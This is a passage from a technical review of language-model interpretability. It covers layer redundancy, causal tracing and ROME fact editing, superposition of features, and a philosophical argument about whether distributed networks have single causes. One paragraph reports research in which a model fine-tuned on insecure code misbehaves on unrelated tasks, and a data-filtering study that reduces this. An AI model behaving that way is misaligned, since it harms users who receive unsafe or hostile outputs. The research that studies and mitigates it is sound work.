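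Lad and colleagues think the first layers are sensitive because they combine word fragments into meaningful units, which all later layers rely on. This makes the first layers necessary for nearly every answer, like the transistors that every video game needed, so being necessary isn't evidence that they decide any particular answer. The result for the middle layers is evidence against the idea that one of them usually decides. However, an average over many predictions can hide a few that depend entirely on one layer, and backup components can make a layer look less important than it was in the intact run.

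Why can a model lose a middle layer so easily? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three possibilities:

- Each layer builds more abstract features from the results of the one before.
- The layers take small steps along a smooth path.
- The layers make similar estimates with different errors, and adding up their outputs averages the errors out.

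They conclude that most layers resemble the third case, an averaged ensemble. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotated the residual stream sharply, while the middle layers rotated it by small and similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across deeper models of the same family, the angle per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If each layer built on the previous one's results, extra layers should add new kinds of processing instead of dividing up the same change. The updates from neighbouring layers also pointed in only weakly related directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

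Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula for prediction error to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of models. They found that the part of the error due to limited depth falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging should produce a power law, and in their small trained networks it produced an exponent close to −1. But a smooth path can produce a similar exponent when training is incomplete, so the fit alone doesn't show that averaging is the cause.

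If the middle layers form an ensemble, the layer where an answer takes the lead is like the ballot that gives a candidate a majority during a count: we can identify it, but it matters no more than the candidate's other ballots. The ensemble finding concerns typical tokens and average error, so it doesn't exclude a specialised layer for a particular task. The abrupt change in Qwen looks more like specialisation, but the study recorded only ranks, so a small contribution could also have produced it.

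Small changes in the residual stream are weak evidence of redundancy on their own, because they occur partly because each state contains everything added before it. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) define a measure of how many distinct states the stream passes through. They prove that if all L layers add equally large, completely unrelated vectors, the measure equals 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.95 for 36 layers. The measure can therefore be below two even when every layer adds something new.

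The pattern may also depend partly on the models' design. Modern transformers usually normalise each block's input but not the running total. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026), this arrangement makes training stable but reduces what the deeper layers contribute. Deep layers may not be as redundant in other designs.

The measured redundancy also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes between replacing a layer with a copy of another and interchanging two layers. Replacement removes one layer's computation and tests whether the other layer can substitute for it, while interchange keeps both computations and tests whether their order matters. Garcia measured how much each change shifted the model's predictions, then used the results to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by the interchange test did several times less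 damage than deleting those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked about equally well.

A third method, based on finding layers with similar representations, ranked layer 7 of Qwen3-8B as the best one to delete, whereas interchange ranked layer 17 first. Deleting layer 7 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17. So anyone who claims that a layer is dispensable has to specify the test. None of these tests concerns a particular answer, and a layer that can swap places with its neighbour may still be needed.

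### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

The best-known attempt to tie answers to particular layers concerned facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved state:

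tracing effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

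They tested this by editing a model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The researchers search for an output v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then set

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

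Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, which records how keys vary over ordinary text, keeps the change to other facts small. Editing a single middle layer this way worked on nearly all facts in one standard test.

Meng and colleagues were cautious about using tracing to locate a fact in an individual layer. They suggested that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well.

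Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine different layers. Editing the layers that researchers usually choose worked even though many facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

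The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves tracing little to predict. But the conclusion also rests on tests of other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up over many others.

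Editing and tracing test different claims about a layer. A successful edit shows that a researcher can change the answer by changing that layer, but doesn't show that the layer produced the original answer. Tracing shows that a restored state carries enough information to help recover the answer. But that state may include information computed by many earlier layers, and when researchers trace MLP outputs, they usually restore five or ten adjacent layers at once.

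Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hase and colleagues, with some exceptions. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models. Editing all the facts in a dataset at the same layer usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. On the hardest dataset, these fixed layers scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma3-12B, while layers chosen by causal tracing scored 0.69 and 0.68. If one layer is nearly best for all these facts, its success reflects how the model responds to edits and is poor evidence of where any particular fact is stored.

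The traced layer also changes with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model, depending on the prompt. These few examples make it harder to claim that a single layer stores a fact.

In some models, edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other methods of locating facts. The weak correlation in Dream therefore reflects edits working over a wider range of layers, not a failure of tracing to find where recall happens.

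Some researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a block of six adjacent layers, and reports that the tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. In some settings, the choice hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma3 succeeded 94.8% of the time when made in the last three layers, 95.2% when made in the layers that tracing selects, and 96.0% when the layers were chosen separately for each input.

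Whether one layer can be said to decide an answer may also depend on the kind of question the model is given. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a proof-of-concept study, concludes from patching that factual recall is localised, while reasoning by association involves representations spread through the network. Even if that is right, "localised" in this literature usually means confined to a range of layers at a particular token, which is a weaker claim than saying that one layer decided the answer.

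### When "layer n decided" would be justified

Someone who claims that one layer decides an answer has to name the prompt, the rival answer and the token position. Position matters because the same layer can affect the answer at one token and have no effect at another. In the experiments in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the model had to complete a sentence with the subject of the previous one. Patching at the subject's position changed the answer in early layers, and patching at the final token changed it in late layers.

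With these details fixed, two patches can test whether the answer was settled at layer n. The researcher takes two prompts with different answers and copies the stream at the last position from the second run into the first. If copying it just before layer n leaves the first answer in place, but copying it just after layer n produces the second answer, then layer n added something decisive at that position. The later layers also did not restore the first answer, although they still had access to the rest of the first prompt. This is a reasonable meaning of "settled", even though a large enough intervention can always change the answer.

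The copied stream still includes the outputs of all the earlier layers, so the researcher also has to patch the output of layer n alone. If this changes the answer and the same patch at any other layer doesn't, the answer depends on layer n in a way it doesn't depend on the others. If the patch changes the answer at each of several layers, those layers share responsibility, even if the lens shows the answer becoming the top prediction at only one of them. If the patch doesn't change the answer at any layer, the answer may depend on several layers together, or a backup component may have compensated for the patch.

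To say that layer n also computed the answer, the researcher has to rule out that it copied a finished result from elsewhere. Earlier positions always matter because they contain the question, so the researcher has to test whether they already contain the chosen answer or only the information needed to choose it. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that they often contain the chosen answer. Layer 25 of Qwen3-4B might pass the patching tests and still fail this one. In that case, it would have determined which letter to write after other layers had determined which option was right.

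## Superposition and what it says about features

Layers, heads and neurons may not be the meaningful parts of a model, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The most popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so most features can't have their own neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

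### The definition

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, start from a simple model of an activation vector h, which has m numbers. There are d features with values f_1 to f_d, and usually most of these values are zero on any one input. Each feature has its own direction w_i, and the vector is the sum

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

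where d is greater than m. A decoder is any rule for estimating the feature values from h. Its quality on feature i is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error on f_i) / (variance of f_i)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average.

A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work by Prieto and colleagues. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, meaning that their dot product isn't zero, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify. Because even two overlapping features in a huge space meet both conditions, the survey adds a measure called the packing degree, which is the number of recoverable features divided by m. People usually use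 "superposition" to mean a packing degree above 1.

Each feature in superposition has its own direction. These directions overlap, and the features share the dimensions of the space and, in an MLP block, the neurons. If two features had the same direction w, the vector would contain (f_1 + f_2)w, and in general no decoder could recover f_1 and f_2 separately.

### Three features in a plane

In a small example from the survey, three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction.

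If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

If the first two features are both active at value 1, each of their readings gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, and the third reading gets −0.5 from each. The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder outputs the right features but at half their values. If all three features are active at value 1, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are active.

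A different decoder can avoid the halving. If it subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides by 1.5, it gives 1, 1, 0 in the second case and is still right in the first. No decoder can undo the cancellation, because it comes from the directions themselves.

For any set of directions of length 1,

reading of feature i = f_i + sum over the other features j of (w_i · w_j) f_j

so interference comes only from features that are active at the same time. This is why sparsity matters. Suppose the three features are active independently. If each is active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have two or three. If each is active 1% of the time, only about 1% of those inputs do, and the simple decoder is almost always right.

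Some overlap is unavoidable when d directions share a space of m dimensions and d is larger than m. If each direction has length 1, the squared overlaps, counted once in each order, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in the plane this minimum is 1.5, and spacing them 120 degrees apart achieves it exactly. When d is much larger than m, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m, or 0.019 for a residual stream with 2,880 numbers. One overlap of that size is harmless, but if a hundred other features are active with value 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.19 when the signs are random and about 1.9 when the signs are all the same, which is larger than the signal.

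### What different decoders can recover

Two features can even fit in one dimension. Give them opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2, and let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both are active, because h is then zero. This happens with probability p², so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

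This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. A linear decoder can't explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, because half the variance of h always comes from the other. Researchers often use linear probes to look for features, and this example shows that a low probe score doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

The width a layer needs depends much more on k, the number of features active at once, than on d, the total number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied a single fixed linear map that has to recover the features on every input with at most k of them active. A width of order k² log d is enough, and for a range of small k almost that much is necessary. For a decoder that searches for a sparse set of values consistent with h, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough, provided the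 directions have suitable properties. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear decoder but only about doubles it for a sparse one. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with width if k stays fixed.

The linear result concerns the worst input, and average accuracy could be much better. The theory also leaves out the case that matters most for real networks. A neuron applies a linear map followed by a nonlinear function to its input, and Shi and colleagues list the width needed by decoders of this kind as an open question.

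### Polysemantic neurons, distributed codes and compression

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neuron must be polysemantic, since every feature has to affect at least one neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the neurons contain (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and (f_1 + f_2)/√2, so both respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a linear decoder recovers both exactly.

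Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training could leave those features on that neuron (the Shi survey and Barez and colleagues both discuss this work). The usual way of labelling neurons, by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate them most, is also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a convincing pattern for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of random directions.

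"Distributed representation" is a term from the 1980s for representing a concept as a pattern across many units. This doesn't require superposition either. Four neurons can represent four concepts with the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Every concept uses every neuron, but the patterns are perpendicular, so they don't interfere.

Superposition doesn't increase the amount of information a vector can hold. If each of m numbers lies between −R and R, and values have to differ by δ before the network can tell them apart, the vector has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states, whichever directions the features use. Sparse features need far fewer states than a typical vector has. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 340 bits, and 2,880 numbers at 16 bits each hold 46,080. The network is short of perpendicular directions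 instead, because the vector has only m of them. An ordinary compression method such as principal component analysis keeps the m most useful directions and discards the rest, which a network in superposition avoids doing.

### Storing features and computing with them

Computing new features from existing ones is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that take yes-or-no features and produce d′ new ones, each true when both inputs in a particular pair are true. If few features are true at once, storing the outputs takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d′. But a network design that can be set up to compute any such list of outputs, in any order, needs on the order of d′ log d′ bits of parameters. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, its width must be at least about √(d′ log d′). So the number of features a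 layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, while the number such a design can compute grows only as m²/log m. This limit applies to designs that can compute every such list, and a network that computes just one may need far fewer parameters.

Hänni and colleagues constructed a network in which neurons share such work. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both features are active. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right value if few features are active. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair. Hänni and colleagues also showed that a suitable random network already makes every such pair readable, so being able to read a feature isn't evidence that training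 put it there or that later layers use it.

There is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task also mixed the features linearly by accident, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the task without the mixing. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, it computed all of them, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the output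 switch to the second feature in every pair they tested. The result depended on the loss, however, and language models are trained with yet another loss, cross-entropy.

Overlap also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron takes input from the direction for "French". Every feature whose direction overlaps with that one is then connected to the neuron too, even if the connection serves no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

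### The toy models

Others had suggested superposition before, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. The input x has n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

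With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features on perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As they became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs with opposite directions. The sharing began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions shows the stages clearly:

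| How often each feature is zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, on perpendicular directions |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance of two forces. For the version without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

sum over i of I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_j · W_i)²

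where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first part falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active, so negative overlaps become free in those cases. This explains the opposite pairs. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU can't remove by itself. The network needs a negative bias as well, and this also weakens the true signal.

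In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, the network either drops the extra feature, gives it the dimension in place of the other feature, or stores both in opposite directions. It switches abruptly between these solutions as importance and sparsity vary, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics. In a related model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, sharing a dimension is worthwhile only for features whose kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when much of the variance comes from rare, large values, as it does for sparse features.

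A feature's importance is only one factor in whether a network drops it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow toy networks represented some features but barely represented others, even when all the features were equivalent. Wide networks represented all of them.

These experiments establish that superposition happens in trained networks, but not that it happens in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy networks are trained to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token.

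### The evidence in trained language models

The unembedding of gpt-oss-120b certainly has more directions than dimensions. It has about 70 token columns for every dimension of the residual stream, so the columns can't all be orthogonal.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect such overlaps to scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's prediction error as it grows. They trained a version of the toy model at many widths, m, and used weight decay, a training setting, to control how many features it represented. When the model represented only the most frequent features, the error came from the ones it left out, so it depended on how common those were. When the model represented all of them, the error fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between directions spread evenly over m dimensions averages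 about 1/m.

They then treated tokens as features in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the token vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Published results for the Chinchilla models gave an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

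The match is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m on average, so this measurement shows that the token vectors are well spread out, but not that training arranged them to limit interference. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues accept that the fit includes errors due to limited depth. They also mention a rival theory that predicts the same 1/m law, in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise that averages out. They think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. They measured overlaps only at the output, so their results provide little evidence about the layers in between.

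The best-known evidence for a middle layer comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The longest list had about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so roughly 12 million were active at least once.

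*Representational Capacity* (2026) takes this result as direct proof of superposition and argues that because the recovered features outnumber the dimensions by orders of magnitude, their directions must be nearly perpendicular. That doesn't follow, because although a large number of directions in a small space must overlap, the overlaps need not be small, and some directions could be near copies of each other. The researchers also chose how many directions to list. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of such lists for Google's Gemma 2 models, warn that 30 million learned directions would not establish that there are 30 million features. Barez and colleagues add that these methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

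Individual neurons provide a different kind of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues, in work that Shi and colleagues review, found neurons in the early layers of Pythia models that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. We would expect this if the compound has a direction across several shared neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons, and each neuron could be responding to a combination of finer features.

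There is also some evidence that overlaps between features affect behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave elsewhere. Minegishi and colleagues propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens those whose directions overlap with it. They tested this in Gemma-2 2B with a mix of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. Removing the same number at random helped less, and filtering with a language model as judge worked about as well as their method. The result supports the idea that nearby directions influence each other, but it doesn't show that features overlap for lack of room, since directions can lie close together even in a space with plenty of it.

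### Why it is still a hypothesis, and the main objections

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues explain that nobody has reported a packing degree for the trained networks they survey. To report one, a researcher would have to list the features in advance, fix a tolerance and a type of decoder, and show that the decoder recovers more features than the layer has dimensions. This is easy in a toy model, because the experimenter made up the features. For a residual stream with 2,880 numbers, it would take at least 2,881 features, each with good independent evidence that the model represents it. Gurnee and colleagues probed for just over a hundred properties.

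One objection is that no such list can exist, because there is no fact about how many features a model has. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the learned list gets longer. Defenders can reply that the hypothesis needs only one list of more than m recoverable features, even if another list could divide the same features more finely.

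This reply works only if there are limits on what can go on the list. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture, but they found no definition of a feature that fully satisfied them. If any readable property counts as a feature, the random networks of Hänni and colleagues pass the test too, since their neurons make a very large number of pairs readable without training. A convincing list would also need evidence that the model uses each feature, for example from changing the feature and observing the output.

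Others object to the assumption that features are directions. Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and that patching this plane changed the models' answers. Such results are evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction. But superposition requires only that many features are, and the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions supports that. A circle could also arise from several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, so how to interpret these results is still disputed.

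It is also unclear whether large models rely on superposition as much as small ones. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a neuron that detects French text, the loss on French rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may represent French in several places, or its other neurons may compensate, so the comparison doesn't show how many of its features overlap. The scaling results suggest that overlap remains important up to 70 billion parameters, but only for the vectors at the output. Researchers look for the neurons and directions behind an answer in the middle layers, and Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition actually describes those layers in trained models or is just a useful way of studying them.

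## Whether superposition rules out a single cause

Even if the middle layers of language models hold their features in superposition, a single component could still be responsible for an answer. Superposition is about how many feature directions share the space and whether they overlap, which is a separate question from how many parts of the network added to the answer.

### One writer or many

A residual stream with only two numbers might represent "Paris" as a direction of length 1. It could also hold one other feature, at right angles to "Paris", or two others, with all three directions 120 degrees apart as in the earlier example. In either case, one neuron can write "Paris" by adding 1 along the "Paris" direction, or ten neurons can each add 0.1.

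| | Two features at right angles | Three overlapping features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron adds 1 | "Paris" reads 1 and the other feature 0. Removing the neuron lowers "Paris" to 0. | "Paris" reads 1 and the others −0.5. Removing the neuron lowers "Paris" to 0. |
| Ten neurons add 0.1 each | "Paris" reads 1 and the other feature 0. Removing one neuron lowers "Paris" to 0.9. | "Paris" reads 1 and the others −0.5. Removing one neuron lowers "Paris" to 0.9. |

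The readings in the intact network depend only on the column, and how much removing a neuron affects "Paris" depends only on the row. So evidence of overlap gives us no information about how many components produced the answer.

Language models belong in the right-hand column, at least at the output, where the vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. They provide examples for both rows. One neuron in Llama-3-8B supplied about a quarter of the difference between "true" and "false", whereas about twenty heads in Qwen3-4B wrote the class of an example sentence along one shared direction. The clear examples for the left-hand column are artificial. When the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network were always active, the network stored two of them at right angles, and each direction got its signal from a single input. In the four-neuron code for four concepts,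 the patterns are perpendicular, but every concept still needs all four neurons.

### The argument from distributed storage

Philosophers developed an argument against single causes long before transformers existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) discuss connectionism, which uses networks of simple units to model the mind. They argue that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist. They take no position on whether those networks are the right models.

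In their view, everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each of which has a meaning and can cause things on its own. Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who knows that a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

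Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network for which such questions seem to have no answer. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it judges 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Each proposition is encoded as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training adjusted the network's 73 weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

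A semantic network, an older kind of model, has a separate node for each proposition. A researcher can delete one node without changing the rest, or check which nodes a question activates. In Network A, each judgement uses many weights and units, and each weight helps with many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues also trained Network B, which learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that proposition to a semantic network would take one new node, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the new proposition.

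William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon concluded in 1990 that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a causal role in a network's judgement. They quote the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who wrote that "failures of the system to meet goal conditions cannot in general be localized" to a particular state or part of a state.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Two networks that learn the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout, so widespread differences don't show that the seventeenth proposition has no separable part. The main argument doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Applied to the search for a responsible component, it runs as follows:

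1. A part of a network can be responsible for an output only if it has one content that we can name.
2. In a network with distributed storage, each neuron and weight carries information about many things, and the information about any one thing is spread over many neurons and weights.
3. If so, no separable part of the network carries just one thing.
4. Therefore, no single part is responsible for an output.

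Storage is distributed in Network A and probably in much of a language model. But it is doubtful that a part must store only one thing to be responsible for an output, or that things stored in the same weights can't be separated.

Neither claim is about superposition as defined earlier. Clark, whose reply is discussed below, calls the storage in such networks "superpositional", but he means that the same weights store many items. Network A receives one proposition at a time, so its hidden units never have to represent two at once, and active features cannot interfere with each other.

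### Whether a responsible part needs one meaning

None of the four claims a researcher might make about a responsible component refers to what the component represents. A researcher can set one hidden unit of Network A to zero while the network judges "Dogs have fur", and check whether the output falls below 0.5. This test has a definite result even though the unit also helps the network judge the other propositions. Halpern's definition of an actual cause likewise refers to variables and their values, not to what they mean. So a hidden unit may have caused the judgement even if Ramsey and colleagues are right that no stored proposition did.

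Knowing that a neuron caused an output explains less than we might want when the neuron represents several features. Suppose it responds to French text and to several unrelated phrases. If we know only that it was needed for one answer, we can't predict what it will do on the next prompt or say which of its features mattered. But for a particular run, we can often identify the feature from the prompt. If the prompt is in French and contains none of the other phrases, the French text activated the neuron. Most runs should be this simple, since features in superposition are rarely active together.

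When two of a neuron's features are active at once, each adds a measurable amount to the neuron's input. Whether both were needed to activate the neuron depends on the size of each contribution and on the neuron's threshold. The same question arises for a neuron with no overlapping features in its input whenever it combines two pieces of evidence.

### Separate memories in shared weights

The claim that shared weights make stored items inseparable is false as a general rule. Consider a memory with no hidden units that stores two facts in one matrix. Each fact has a key, which is the input that asks for it, and a value, which is the output it should give:

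W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ

Let the keys be k_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and k_2 = (1, −1)/√2, which are at right angles and have length 1. If the values contain no zeros, every weight in W includes a contribution from both facts, and nobody could point to the weights that store the first one. When the input is k_1, the output is

W k_1 = v_1 (k_1 · k_1) + v_2 (k_2 · k_1) = v_1

The second fact contributes nothing, although the computation uses every weight that helps to store it. So the question of which fact is responsible for the output has a clear answer here. A researcher can also delete the second fact by subtracting v_2 k_2ᵀ, which changes every weight but leaves recall of the first fact intact. The separable parts are the terms of a sum, so examining the weights one by one will not reveal them.

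When the keys for two facts overlap, the facts are only approximately separate. If the dot product of the keys is 0.1, querying the first fact returns v_1 + 0.1 v_2, and deleting the second fact also removes the 0.1 v_2 error. The second fact therefore affects recall of the first, but a researcher can still say how large the effect is.

Ramsey and colleagues considered the possibility of such a hidden code. Their critics pointed out that a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out something similar in their networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They replied that critics had to show that a hidden code was likely and not merely possible.

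That was a fair reply in 1990. The matrix above shows that some networks with fully shared weights have such codes, but it doesn't show that Network A does. Network A's hidden units are nonlinear and need not separate the propositions as cleanly. In language models, ROME can change one fact at a time in an MLP matrix, which is some evidence of a separable code. It isn't conclusive, because an edit can also override a fact stored elsewhere.

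*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) gives a counterexample to the idea that if the nodes and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so are all the other representations they encode. That idea closely fits the matrix case. According to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), the counterexample is a very simple network in which a researcher can add or delete one distributed representation. A defender of the original argument could ask whether the separable part of such a network is really the distributed part. In the matrix, the separable part is distributed across the weights, because each fact is a pattern over all of them. But the keys are separate directions, and the facts are easy to tell apart only because someone chose the keys in advance, whereas in a trained model researchers have to find the keys.

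### Activation patterns and standing beliefs

Other critics looked for the separate states in the hidden units' activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own pattern, so the critics suggested that the pattern is the network's belief.

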